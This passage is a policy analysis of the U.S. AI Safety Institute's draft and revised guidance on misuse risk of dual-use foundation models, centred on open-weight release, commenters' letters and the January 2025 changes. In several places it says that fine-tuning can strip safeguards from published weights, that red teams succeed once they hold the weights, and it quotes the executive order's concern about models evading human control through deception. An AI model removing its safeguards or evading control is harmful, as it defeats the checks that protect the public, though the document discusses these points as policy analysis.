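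Under Recommendation 6.2.3, on responding to misuse, a developer that can't effectively reduce access to a model should plan how known misuse will affect its future development and deployment decisions. For example, a company that learns its model was used in ransomware attacks might offer the next one only through an API. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't address misuse of the model already released.

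### The safeguards in Appendix B

Appendix B says developers should consider "when it is appropriate" to make weights widely available, and warns that afterwards they have very few ways to withdraw the model or prevent others from sharing and modifying it. An endnote adds that safeguards in the surrounding application, such as limits on who may use the model, become less effective once attackers have the weights. It also says that developers should weigh any restriction against the benefits of access for innovation and research, including safety research, and that keeping weights private only works if the developer can prevent theft.

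The appendix lists 14 example safeguards, and they differ greatly in what they can do for an open release:

- Three change the model during training, for example by filtering the data, so they are still present in a downloaded copy.
- Three are choices to make before publication: widening access gradually, deciding whether to publish the weights at all, and abandoning or substantially changing a model that is too dangerous.
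- The other eight depend on controlling the model or its users. They include blocking suspicious requests, restricting accounts and returning to an earlier version.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, put the number incompatible with open release at nine in its comment on the draft.

Evidence on the three training safeguards is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and that one method did this using less than 1% of the computing power used in training. That method also discarded many harmless documents, and another group found that a filter had little effect on gpt-oss. Training a model to resist modification can make an attacker's work slower and more expensive, but enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text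 models to disable their safeguards.

### An open-weight developer and the 21 practices

Suppose a second company plans to publish the weights of a large model next month, and the model is as useful to ransomware groups as the one in the earlier example. The table shows which of the draft's practices the company could still follow for this model once the weights are public, and which it would have completed by then. The institute did not sort the practices this way, and a few could reasonably go in another row.

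| Practices | Can the company follow them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3, 2.1 and 2.2: forecasts, thresholds and plans | Yes, unchanged | The company does this work before release |
| 4.1 and 4.2: capability tests and red teams | Yes, unchanged | It tests the model before release, assuming that attackers have the weights |
| 5.1 and 5.3: assessing and deciding on deployment | Yes, unchanged | It still controls whether and how to release the model |
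| 6.3, 7.1 and 7.2: staff reports and transparency | Yes, unchanged | These depend only on the company's own conduct |
| 5.2: safeguards | In part | Attackers can remove filters, and only changes made in training remain in the model |
| 6.1: monitoring | In part | It can watch its own API and ask hosts for reports, but cannot see private use |
| 6.2: incident response | In part | It can investigate and issue warnings, but cannot withdraw the model |
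| 6.4 and 6.5: safe harbor and bounties | In part | It can protect and pay researchers, but cannot make users install a corrected version |
| 7.3: incident reports | In part | It can report only the incidents it hears about |
| 3.1 to 3.3: preventing theft | No | Nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, twelve of the draft's practices apply unchanged, six apply in part, and the three on theft no longer apply. Dropping those three is consistent with the guidance, because Objective 3 asks developers to prevent theft only where this is necessary to manage misuse risk. They still matter before publication, because if tests show that the model is too dangerous to release, withholding it works only if nobody has already taken a copy.

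The count understates the change because the practices that apply only in part include those a company relies on when its forecasts or tests turn out to be wrong. Transparency also matters more, since a business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has to provide protections that an API operator would otherwise supply. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview held five days after the draft came out, the institute's director Elizabeth Kelly said the guidance could help companies adopting a model know what to ask its developer. An open-weight developer can help them by publishing the steps that downstream users should take, as Practice 7.1 recommends.

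### Why testing and the release decision matter more

The second company starts with the same invented figures as the first. Twenty ransomware groups would cause $22.5 million a year in added damage, or about $1.1 million per group, and the company has a threshold of $10 million and a stricter limit of $5 million. API safeguards brought the first company close to the stricter limit. The red team succeeded every time it had the weights, so the second company can't claim any reduction and would be far over its threshold.

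The company could try to make the model itself safer, but to get down to $5 million, its measures would have to prevent about 78% of the added damage and still work after an attacker has modified the model. Filtering the training data is the obvious candidate, but Casper and colleagues count cybersecurity among the open questions, because the knowledge needed to attack a network is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it. A filter strict enough to stop the ransomware groups might also make the model worse at the legitimate programming work the company built it for.

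The company might argue instead that most of the groups couldn't use the model. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and technical skill, so they expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. If only four of the 20 groups could do this, the added damage would be $4.5 million a year. That would be within the limit, so the company could publish the weights and still follow the draft.

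But the same framework warns that once somebody has made a harmful version of a model, others can pass it on. One capable group might remove the safeguards and sell access to the other 19. All 20 groups would then be using the model, and the added damage would return to $22.5 million a year.

Suppose a company that offered its model through an API made an equally bad mistake, noticed it after three months and withdrew the model. The damage would be about $5.6 million. If the groups kept using the published weights for three years, the same error in the estimate would lead to $67.5 million in damage, 12 times as much. This calculation assumes that damage occurs at a constant rate and that withdrawing the API stops it completely, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

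A developer that releases weights therefore has to do most of its risk management beforehand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that because open release is irreversible, every step a developer takes before it matters more. In this example, the company would need good evidence that the other 16 groups couldn't get a working copy. It might have to ask experts on criminal markets as well as test the model.

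Gradual release is the most useful option in the draft for a company in this position. The company could offer the model through an API for six months, study the attempts at misuse and then reconsider publishing the weights. This would improve its estimate, but the estimate would still be incomplete because a cautious criminal group has little reason to reveal its methods on a monitored service if it expects to download the model later.

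### The case for a single standard

An important advantage of the institute's approach is that developers judge every form of release by the risk that remains. A ban on releasing the weights of models above a certain size would block some harmless models and miss some dangerous small ones. Exempting open-weight models from the deployment objective would apply the weakest test to the releases that are hardest to reverse. Under the draft, a developer may publish a model without any monitoring if it adds almost nothing to what criminals can already do, but a model that adds a great deal needs effective safeguards however the developer releases it.

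The standard also constrains closed developers, who can't assume that a model is safe because its weights are private. Objective 3 has them account for the risk of theft, so offering a model only through an API does little to lower its assessed risk if the company's security is poor.

Under the draft, developers weigh a model's benefits, including those of openness, when they set their risk thresholds. A developer that expects its open model to help hospitals or independent safety researchers may therefore accept more risk than it would for a product with less public value. This fits the position NTIA took the same week, that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights. But the approach leaves much to the judgment of developers, who have an interest in overestimating the benefits of their own models.

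OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b suggest how a capable open model might pass. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed about as well. A developer looking only at the score might have kept the weights private, but similar models were already available to download. A developer following Practice 1.2 would compare its model with those alternatives and could conclude that publishing it would add little risk. The test covers only one kind of misuse, so the developer would still have to make the comparison for its other threat profiles.

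### What the draft offered in place of control

A single standard is fair only if open-weight developers have a realistic way to meet it. The institute told them clearly what they would lose by publishing weights but offered few substitutes. It left them to work out for themselves how to monitor independent use, and its advice on responding to misuse concerned future models. It suggested no method for testing whether a safeguard would survive fine-tuning, and it did not specify what evidence would be enough to justify a release.

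This was partly because the science was not ready, so the institute had no proven methods to recommend. Even in November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described technical protections for open-weight models as immature. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to modify models realistically in tests and how to trace the spread and use of published models. Kelly also told CSIS that the institute expected to revise its guidance quickly, and saw a possible role for joint testing of open-source models with other countries' safety institutes. Such testing might have helped smaller developers that couldn't afford thorough tests of their own.

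Still, the institute could have been more specific without claiming that any method was proven. It could have explained which practices require developers to control a model after release and suggested an alternative for each, as Tse and colleagues later set out to do. It could also have told developers to include fine-tuning in their tests and to ask hosting sites to look for versions designed for misuse. The institute added both points in January 2025, when it revised several provisions on open weights.

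## The case that the guidance burdened open release

By 9 September 2024, when the first comment period closed, think tanks, software groups, business associations and academics had told the AI Safety Institute that its draft was a poor fit for open-weight developers. Most of them used "open source" to mean any model whose weights the public can download.

The harshest letter came from TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung, 2024) called the guidance "inherently hostile" to open-sourcing AI models. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who wrote for himself, accepted in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1* (Ball, 2024) that the draft did not explicitly disfavour open-source AI, but thought the institute had treated it as an "inconvenient afterthought". The International Center for Law & Economics feared that the draft would push the field towards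 closed models and concentrate power in a few large companies.

Mozilla and the AI Alliance, which build or promote open software, each sent a letter. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had a practical stake in the question because it also distributes a tool for running language models on one's own computer. The AI Alliance is a group of companies, universities and non-profits that favour open AI development. It noted that its letter did not necessarily reflect the views of any one member.

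The business associations were less hostile to the draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) supported NIST's wider work on AI, and SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 companies in software, publishing and data, called the draft a productive first step. Four researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy praised the draft's emphasis on transparency and researcher access, but they wanted developers to base the release decision on marginal risk (Princeton CITP, 2024).

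### Practices that developers cannot carry out after release

The AI Alliance complained that Objectives 5 and 6, on deployment and monitoring, assumed developers could withdraw a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour, which they cannot do once the weights are public. Jung made the same complaint about Appendix B, which suggests returning to an earlier version of the model as one safeguard. Mozilla added that collecting data from a model on somebody else's computer would probably violate that person's privacy.

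The institute had anticipated part of this criticism by asking for monitoring only "where possible" and giving separate advice on models that developers cannot withdraw. An open-weight developer can therefore monitor only its own API without departing from the guidance. The critics were still right that these practices are of very little use to such a developer.

The critics' case against Objective 3, on preventing theft, was weaker. Ball read it as implying that a developer who publishes weights has failed the objective. ICLE warned that security measures and limits on access to weights, if applied to everyone, could effectively shut down many open-source projects. However, the U.S. AI Safety Institute defined model theft as unauthorized access, and a developer who publishes its weights has authorized everyone to access them. The objective also applies only where preventing theft is necessary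 to manage misuse risk. Neither qualification appears in the title of Practice 3.3, "Maintain security practices sufficient to prevent model theft", so somebody using the practices as a checklist could easily miss them. The AI Alliance asked for a sentence confirming that secrecy matters only for proprietary models, and the institute could have added it without any drawback.

Ball counted nine of Appendix B's 14 safeguards as incompatible with open release. Eight of the 14 depend on controlling the model or its users, and the ninth he counted was probably gradual access, which a developer can still offer before publication. The difference hardly affects his argument, since eight is still more than half the list. He thought a tenth safeguard seemed to caution against open release altogether.

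Ball's main suggestion was to give open-source developers more specific guidance, for example on using new methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. The institute had already listed such methods in Appendix B, but only in one line, with one reference and no advice on using them.

Mozilla, the AI Alliance, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and SIIA thought the institute had addressed the wrong people. They wanted guidance for everyone who handles a model, including the businesses that adapt and use it. The AI Alliance pointed out that the same technical task can carry very different risks. Summarizing a restaurant's lunch menu is harmless, while summarizing threats from a terrorist organization is not, and the business that builds the application knows which it is doing. If NIST would not widen the guidance, the Alliance wanted it to cover only the risks that initial developers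 are uniquely placed to reduce.

The argument for sharing responsibility along the supply chain works well for accidents and careless use, which the Alliance counted as misuse, but the institute's guidance covers only deliberate harm. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model can add filters and check who is using it, but a ransomware group that downloads the same model is its own deployer and will do neither, so sharing responsibility doesn't help in that case.

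Researchers at Princeton CITP had a better answer to this problem, which was for developers to strengthen the places where attacks happen, which they called attack surfaces. The attack surface for disinformation is usually a social media platform, and for hacking it may be the software that runs critical infrastructure. A developer could give the maintainers of that software early access to a new model so they could find and fix flaws before attackers do. It could also let platforms use a private tool for detecting text its model has generated. The researchers conceded that sophisticated attackers could avoid such detection by using open-weight models, but expected the tool to catch those with fewer resources.

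Giving maintainers a head start works even if the developer later publishes the weights, because it doesn't depend on controlling the attacker. The institute had asked developers to consider such defences (Practice 1.2) but not to help build them.

### The cost for small and collaborative developers

Mozilla argued that the practices placed a disproportionate burden on every developer outside a "small handful of very large AI companies". A large company can pay for independent red teams, bounties and incident drills more easily than a university laboratory or a start-up can. The institute acknowledged that developers might lack the staff or outside contacts to assess some risks.

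Mozilla's more original argument was that the institute had imagined a single developer that builds a series of models and remembers what it learned from each. Open-source projects often pass from one group to another, split into separate versions and combine parts from several sources. Contributors may publish code and weights throughout development, so there may be no single moment of deployment at which to make the decision in Objective 5. A project without a formal structure may also have nobody with the authority to set its risk threshold.

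Mozilla also saw a problem with the practices that rely on comparisons between models. To forecast a planned model's capabilities, a developer needs test results from similar models, and a small developer can get them only if other companies publish theirs. The institute recommended publishing test results, but it let developers share much of their other documentation only with selected parties, which are unlikely to include a volunteer project.

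This burden is smaller than Mozilla suggested because the draft is mainly for the initial developers of very large models. A volunteer who fine-tunes somebody else's model has little to do under the guidance. The complaint is stronger for non-profits, universities and young companies that train a large model themselves.

Some open-source developers can do part of the safety work. The AI Alliance cited Aurora-M, an open-source multilingual model whose developers fine-tuned it on human-reviewed safety instructions with the concerns of Executive Order 14110 in mind. The Alliance did not say how much this cost.

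Mozilla proposed varying the requirements with a project's size or impact. It admitted that this might introduce additional risk but expected more developers to take part. Tiers based on size would be hard to defend in this kind of guidance, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small team builds it. Tiers based on impact would be close to the institute's existing proposal, which called for stricter safeguards and tests as the risk increased. Small developers might have gained more from shared tests and red teams, which Mozilla also requested.

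### The benefits of openness and marginal risk

Most of the letters shared the complaint that the institute had not followed NTIA, which had compared the added risks of open models with their added benefits. Jung thought the two Commerce Department documents took "irreconcilable" positions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned of fragmentation, and the AI Alliance wanted the institute to adopt NTIA's standard explicitly. ICLE considered this standard a second choice. It preferred regulators to act on harms already observed, an approach that would work poorly for rare disasters such as a biological attack.

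The commenters described several benefits of open models. The AI Alliance argued that outsiders can examine open models for weaknesses and that these models create competition that benefits the public. Ball noted that on the day the draft came out, NIST also released a model evaluation tool that worked only on open-source models. Meta (2024), which publishes the Llama models, had told NTIA in March that US government departments were building tools on Llama 2.

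Some of the economic claims were much weaker. The AI Alliance cited an estimate that AI could add $10 trillion to the world economy, and ICLE cited similar forecasts. These figures cover AI in general, or generative AI, and don't measure how much would be lost if developers kept some weights private.

Practice 2.1 has developers weigh benefits when they set the risk thresholds on which the release decision depends. Jung was therefore wrong to claim that the institute mentioned weighing benefits only once, in a note on the last page.

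He also overlooked Practice 1.2 when he credited the institute with only a partial version of marginal-risk analysis. He found that version in Practices 1.3 and 4.1, where developers compare a new model with older ones, mainly to estimate what the new model can do. The real marginal-risk test is the impact assessment in Practice 1.2. The institute cited a paper on open foundation models in an endnote there, co-written by Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton signatories. The Princeton researchers cited the same paper in their letter to explain marginal risk.

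Still, the critics had found an inconsistency. Practice 1.2 counts only the harm a model would add to what other tools already make possible, but the glossary's definition of misuse risk includes no such comparison, and Objective 5 uses the term as the glossary does. In the invented ransomware example, 20 groups do $62.5 million of damage a year once they have a sufficiently capable model. If another company has already published one, a second model that is no better would have zero impact under Practice 1.2. But a cautious lawyer who read only the glossary and Objective 5 might attribute to the new model every attack in which criminals used it, up to the full $62.5 million, and advise against publishing it. Mozilla proposed fixing this by writing marginal risk into the definition.

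Under Practice 5.1, the institute also asked how each form of access would change the risk, but not how it would change the benefits. Developers were to set one threshold for each threat profile, so a company choosing between an API and published weights would compare both with the same limit for ransomware, even though publishing the weights might help many researchers and hospitals that the API would not. The company was free to set a higher limit for this reason, but the institute didn't suggest doing so. It specifically weighed the benefits of access to weights only in the note Jung found.

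Princeton CITP argued that developers will exaggerate the risk a new model adds if they optimize it but not the older models they compare it with. NIST told developers to optimize a new model reasonably well before testing it (Practice 4.1), but gave no such instruction for the older ones. Attackers can get more out of an existing model by adding specialized software or giving it more computing power for each task, and this may improve its offensive abilities as much as a new generation of models would.

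### How much "dual-use" covers

ICLE objected to the term "dual-use". It argued that almost any tool has both harmless and harmful uses, so the label could cover nearly all useful AI and suggest that a model is dangerous before anyone has shown that it is. It gave the example of encryption, which helps people avoid oversight. It also asked whether the institute's list of risks was complete, and whether "deception" might include political parody.

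The encryption example doesn't fit because the definition covers only large AI models, not ordinary encryption software. The worry about parody has more support in the text. The executive order refers to models that evade human control through deception or obfuscation. In the draft's introduction, the U.S. AI Safety Institute shortened this to the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation", which could describe much ordinary dishonesty and some parody.

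The draft also made its scope less clear by using "foundation models" as shorthand for dual-use foundation models, while its glossary defines "foundation model" without the condition about dangerous tasks. A developer who looked up the shorter term could conclude that the guidance covered every large general-purpose model, including harmless ones.

Mozilla was more worried about the minimum parameter count. It asked whether four models of four billion parameters each, running together, would count as one dual-use foundation model. Each is well below the 10 billion that NTIA took as the minimum, but together they have 16 billion. The institute's definition leaves this unclear, which matters for open-source developers because they often combine components from different groups.

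Mozilla's proposal for the glossary would have created a worse problem. Mozilla wanted the institute to define both misuse and jailbreaking as violations of a model's licence or terms of service, because people who adapt open models often have good reasons to change how the models behave. But many open-source licences are permissive. If a licence doesn't forbid building a biological weapon, using the model to build one would not count as misuse under this definition.

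### How voluntary guidance might become an expected standard

These objections matter more if developers cannot ignore the guidance without consequence, and SIIA doubted that they could. It observed that policymakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, citing Colorado's new AI law, and asked the institute to consider what would happen if a regulator made individual practices compulsory. In an article on SIIA's letter, Abbate and Lekas accepted that NIST is not a regulator but noted that lawmakers increasingly treat its recommendations as a baseline.

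SIIA used Objective 5 as an example. It acknowledged that developers set their own risk tolerance, but predicted that others would expect them to reduce the risk of harm to zero. It wrote that this would be extremely difficult for any developer, and harder or even impossible for one that publishes weights. The draft does not call for zero risk, so the argument depends on how others would use the document.

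The Colorado example shows that legislators were willing to rely on NIST's work, but it does not show that any had adopted AI 800-1, which was then a draft about six weeks old. The closest federal precedent, the executive order's reporting requirement, did not make NIST's practices mandatory.

The letters are some of the better evidence for SIIA's concern. Jung wondered how open-source developers could "comply" with the practices on theft. The AI Alliance wrote that the institute "mandates" safeguards, and ICLE discussed the whole document as if it were regulation. ICLE also thought the institute appeared to recommend broad liability for developers, although the draft contains no such proposal. If specialists in technology policy read voluntary guidance this way, a legislator or a judge might too.

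ICLE's own preferred approach could make this more likely. It wanted courts to decide case by case what care a developer owes, and to place responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would need something to compare the developer's conduct with, and NIST's recommended practices would be an obvious candidate.

Open-weight developers would be harmed most if the practices became legal requirements. Suppose a state required all developers to monitor their models for misuse and left out the words "where possible". A company with an API could comply by hiring more staff, but an open-weight developer could not comply at all. Clear exceptions inside each practice would reduce this danger, because anyone copying the text would be more likely to keep them than a general statement in the introduction.

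### The edits the letters requested

Mozilla and the AI Alliance went through the draft objective by objective.

| Objective | Edits Mozilla requested | Edits the AI Alliance requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipating misuse | Reproducible methods for identifying and assessing threats; help for community projects with forecasts; use of marginal risk | A list of risk areas for developers to concentrate on |
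| 2. Planning | Advice on how communities can agree on acceptable risk; strategies that don't rely on secrecy | Collaborative plans that change over time, with developers handling the risks they are best equipped to reduce |
| 3. Theft | A replacement for "model theft", such as "Malicious Model Adaptation"; advice on balancing security with access | A statement that secrecy is necessary only for proprietary models at significant risk of theft |
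| 4. Measurement | Open benchmarks and shared results; tests for separate components; community red-teaming | A framework for measuring misuse risk |
| 5. Deployment | A definition of deployment for open projects; community safeguards; advice on setting risk tolerance without a formal organization | Red-teaming and fine-tuning before release; guides and safety tools for downstream businesses |
| 6. Monitoring and response | Recognition that developers can't monitor local use; public data on incidents; guidance on responsibility for modified versions | Ways for users to report harmful outputs; bounties; a commitment to fix problems |
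| 7. Transparency | More examples of good documentation; expectations that vary with the type of project | Freedom to choose methods that suit the model |

The institute had already recommended red-teaming, bounties and advice for downstream businesses in the draft, so the AI Alliance was partly asking for an open-source version of existing practices. Mozilla also wanted the institute to define "open-source" and to describe "gradients of access", from a chat window to a full download, with the risks of each. That description would have expanded the brief comparison of access levels in Practice 5.1 into something a developer could use.

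The other writers asked for fewer changes:

- Jung wanted two separate documents, one for open models and one for closed. Failing that, he wanted the institute to mark which practices apply to each and explain the measures for open models using NTIA's framework. TechFreedom (2024) repeated the request for such markings in October, in comments for a public meeting of the National AI Advisory Committee.
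- Ball asked for more specific guidance for open-source developers.
- ICLE asked the institute to clarify which risks it meant, concentrate on demonstrable harms or marginal risk, and revise its approach as evidence came in.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce requested a point-by-point comparison with the NTIA report and a description of each party's role, including those who fine-tune models. It also wanted confirmation that companies need not publish their risk documentation.
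- SIIA asked the institute to account for differences in openness and design, collect existing research in one place, and consult its own consortium of outside organizations before going further.
- Princeton CITP wanted developers to measure marginal risk and update the results as more capable open models appeared. Where that risk was low, it suggested cooperation with likely targets as an alternative to delaying a release. It also recommended tests of AI agents, which can carry out attacks over many steps.

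Some of these requests conflict. The AI Alliance wanted guidance that would not single out one type of model, while Jung wanted to divide the guidance by type. Separate documents would be clearer for a developer that has already decided to publish its weights, but they would be little help to one that is still deciding, because neither would be the natural place to compare the risks and benefits of both options. Marking each practice, Jung's fallback, would give open-weight developers most of the clarity they wanted and keep the comparison in one place.

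The institute published its revision four months after the comments closed, and the AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations.

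## What the January 2025 draft changed

The second draft kept the first draft's seven objectives but changed much of the content under them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cut the number of practices from 21 to 20, described the roles of people and companies other than the initial developer, and added three appendices. Two of these, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, fill 28 of the 64 numbered pages, while the objectives and practices take up 16.

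NIST's announcement listed five main changes: more detail on testing, the appendices on particular dangers, more emphasis on marginal risk, revisions to make the guidelines more useful to open-model developers, and advice for the rest of the supply chain. It did not mention that the institute had also softened or dropped several provisions.

| Provision | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
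|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misuse risk, with a comparison to other tools in Practice 1.2 | The "additional or novel" misuse risk of a model |
| Developer's size | No allowance | Implementation may vary with size and resources |
| Practice 2.1 | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to mitigations |
| Objective 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect against unauthorized access "if necessary" |
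| Recommendation 5.1.2 | Sharing weights limits monitoring and response | No such warning |
| Practice 5.3 | Modify, delay or cancel a deployment that is too risky | Modify or delay it |
| Recommendation 6.1.6 | Look for other ways to monitor models that people run independently | Track incidents with hosts, cloud companies, researchers and law enforcement |
| Recommendation 6.2.3 | Use known misuse to guide later decisions when weights are public | The same advice, without mentioning weights |
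| Practice 7.2 | Inform independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | Inform others in the supply chain, as appropriate |
| Appendix B | 14 example safeguards | 20 example mitigations |

### Marginal risk and risk thresholds

The first draft already recommended that developers compare a model with other available tools, but only in one place. The U.S. AI Safety Institute moved the comparison into the scope of the second draft, citing NTIA's report in a note, and repeated it in the new Practice 1.3 on risk assessment. Mozilla had proposed adding it to the glossary's definition of misuse risk, but that definition still covers only the probability and size of the harm.

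The second draft omits the first draft's guidance on weighing a model's potential benefits against its misuse risks. That guidance applied to setting thresholds and, in an endnote, to restricting weights. Developers now consider the costs and benefits of their planned mitigations, and can revise their plans if they come to expect more benefit from a model. An open-weight developer could count lost research as a cost of withholding the weights, but the guidance doesn't provide support for that argument. Critics had wanted the institute to follow NTIA, and it adopted NTIA's approach to measuring risk but not its comparison of risks and benefits.

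Practice 2.1 changed more. The developer in the earlier ransomware example no longer has to set a limit of $10 million in added damage a year. It could instead decide that a model able to complete most of a network intrusion needs identity checks, filters and a gradual launch, and record why it considers these safeguards adequate. This approach resembles the capability thresholds that most AI companies already used.

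Like those thresholds, the new approach is easier to apply than a limit on damage but harder for an outsider to check. A company that expects $12 million of damage has exceeded a $10 million limit, but whether its mitigations are "adequate" is a matter of opinion. The institute still wanted developers to show that a deployment was within their own risk tolerances, but no longer asked them to record those tolerances when planning.

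The margin of safety became less useful for a similar reason. The July 2024 draft defined it as the gap between the estimated risk and the most risk the developer would accept. The January 2025 draft redefined it as a buffer between the estimated risk and the risk the model actually presents once deployed. The buffer sensibly allows for errors in the estimate, but a developer still needs a limit to compare the corrected estimate with.

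### From theft to unauthorized access

The U.S. AI Safety Institute replaced "model theft" with "unauthorized access", which it defined as access without the developer's permission. It also distinguished this from unauthorized use, in which someone with legitimate access jailbreaks the model or breaks the terms of service. Downloading published weights is therefore not unauthorized access, but using them for extortion could be unauthorized use.

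Under the new Practice 3.1, a developer first asks whether unauthorized access would create or significantly increase misuse risk, and estimates the size of that risk only if the answer is yes. A company planning to publish its weights would usually answer yes while it is still testing the model and no after release. This practice and the words "if necessary" in the title of Objective 3 address the complaint that an open-weight developer fails the objective by definition.

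In the January 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute dropped one practice, 3.2, which called for developers to compare a planned model's risk with their risk tolerance before building it. The practice's most demanding instruction, to "adjust or halt further development", became one of five recommendations on security. In the first draft, a developer made that decision by combining the model's expected capabilities with the probability of theft. Under the January draft, a developer should adjust or halt its work when it learns that the risk of unauthorized access has increased. It should also build a model that relies on secrecy only once that risk is "sufficiently mitigated", but the institute no longer described how to determine this.

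### Testing, deployment and disclosure

The institute made the advice on testing stricter in some ways. It told developers to get the best performance they could from a model, including by fine-tuning it, whereas in the first draft it had asked only for reasonable optimization. It also told them to test during training, after training and once the model is part of a product. Where they have the information, developers should compare their past risk predictions with what happened after similar models came out. Over time, these comparisons would show which forecasting methods are reliable.

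Some of the advice on red teams is weaker in the second draft. The U.S. AI Safety Institute first told developers to rely on independent outside experts, and to claim that an attacker was unlikely to succeed only if a well-resourced team had failed. Now independence is one of several factors to consider when choosing a team, and the Institute has dropped both the rule about what a developer may claim and the instruction to say how long the results stay valid. Developers should instead consider how quickly they could fix a flaw that becomes public, though a fix is little help once the weights are published.

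The January 2025 draft changed the title of Practice 5.3 from "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" to "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments." It also dropped cancellation from the options, and in Appendix B it replaced the suggestion not to develop a dangerous model with a suggestion to delay its development. A conscientious company can still cancel a project or delay it indefinitely. The change matters more to an employee or auditor who opposes a launch, because they can no longer cite cancellation as an option listed in the guidance.

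The January 2025 draft strengthens some disclosure recommendations and weakens another. Transparency reports now cover tests after deployment as well as before, and developers should give the public, not just staff and contractors, a way to report problems. However, Practice 7.2 no longer asks developers to inform people who are independent of the project and able to expose its failings. The U.S. AI Safety Institute instead recommends sharing the information "as appropriate" with other developers and businesses, to advance the science of AI safety. Other developers may learn a lot from it, but they have less reason to expose a rival's weak safeguards if their own are no better.

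### The provisions on released weights

In the first draft's deployment chapter, the institute gave releasing weights as an example of increasing access to a model and warned that doing so limits a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. It removed both passages from the January 2025 draft. The glossary still lists weights as a distribution channel, and now also lists full models on open-source repositories, so publishing weights still counts as deployment. But Objective 5 does not discuss how publishing weights differs from launching an API.

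The discussion of releasing model weights is now in Appendix B, in a new group of mitigations called "Release the model in stages". The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested offering a model through an API to understand its effects before making the weights available. It kept the warning that developers have very few ways to reverse a release of weights or stop people from sharing and modifying the model. This advice is more practical than that in the first draft, which only advised developers to consider when publishing weights was appropriate, but the warning is easier to overlook in an appendix.

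The institute also revised its advice on monitoring. The first draft told open-weight developers to look for alternatives to direct monitoring but named none. The January draft suggests that all developers track real-world incidents with help from companies that host or adapt models, cloud providers, researchers and the police. For published weights, Appendix B also suggests that developers provide a way for people to report misuse to them, and that they work with hosting platforms against versions made to increase misuse.

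This could help against harmful versions that criminals share openly, but no one would report a modified version that a group keeps on its own computers. Cooperation with the police could still reveal that the group had used the model, but probably only after an attack.

The institute also cut "where possible" from the title of Practice 6.1, which is now "Monitor for evidence of misuse", and told developers in the text below to account for "differences in deployment strategies". The meaning is much the same, but a legislator who copied only the titles would now leave out the exception for open-weight developers, so the change slightly strengthens SIIA's concern about voluntary guidance becoming law.

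Appendix B is now more useful to open-weight developers because 13 of its 20 mitigations don't depend on controlling the model or its users, up from six of the original 14. The additions include unlearning (training a model to lose harmful knowledge) and three forms of cooperation with outsiders to make attacks harder. The institute did not change the line or the reference on methods that make safeguards hard to remove by fine-tuning, which Ball had singled out.

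### Roles for the rest of the supply chain

The new section on the supply chain has a short paragraph of advice for each of eight groups: cloud and other computing providers, sites that host models, businesses that adapt or deploy models, app stores and similar platforms, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies, and the public.

The advice to hosting sites matters most for open-weight models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that these sites adopt terms of service to reduce misuse, look for evidence of violations and enforce their rules. Businesses that adapt a model can start from the information its developer provides, then concentrate on the objectives for deployment and monitoring. App stores can add safeguards to models that people use directly on their platforms.

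The section for computing providers is narrower. In it, the institute asked them to protect developers' weights from intruders, but not to watch for customers who rent computers to run a downloaded model for criminal purposes. Recommendation 6.1.6 may give them some responsibility for such cases, since it lists cloud providers among those who can help developers track misuse.

In the draft, the role of government agencies is to study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the criminal law, and help society become more resilient to attacks. This reflects several critics' earlier point that the developer is not always best placed to prevent harm.

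### Appendix C: what a test can show

Appendix C is a guide to choosing tests and interpreting their results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute classified tests by five characteristics:

- **Setting.** The model might answer written questions, use software tools, operate a computer, talk to people, or take part in a physical or simulated experiment.
- **Grading.** Some answers are plainly right or wrong, some need an expert with a marking guide, and some tests depend on whether the model achieved a result, such as getting into a computer.
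- **The model's role.** It can work alone or assist a person. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better people do with the model than without it.
- **The conclusion.** A realistic test can indicate how useful a model would be to criminals. A less realistic one may only show how it compares with another model or a human expert.
- **Closeness to misuse.** The task can be nearly identical to the real one, a safe substitute, one step of it, something that needs similar skills, or something much easier.

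The last two characteristics are the most useful for deciding whether to release a model. The hacking puzzles in the ransomware example require skills similar to those used in real attacks, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating damage. An authorized attempt to break into a working company network would be much closer to the real crime.

Comparisons also need to treat both models equally. Suppose a new model solves 60% of the puzzles with specialized software and an older, downloadable one solves 40% without it. The new model seems to add 20 percentage points, but if the older one reaches 58% with the same software, the real difference is two points. Princeton CITP had warned about this error. The institute responded in part in Appendix E by suggesting that evaluators record or equalize the computing costs of different models, but it did not tell developers to put as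 much effort into improving the older model's results.

### Appendix D: chemical and biological misuse

Appendix D applies the guidance to the most severe harms it covers. Developers rarely know enough about terrorists or weapons programmes to judge these risks alone, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute proposed that they assess what their models can do and that the government contribute what it knows about likely attackers and past attempts.

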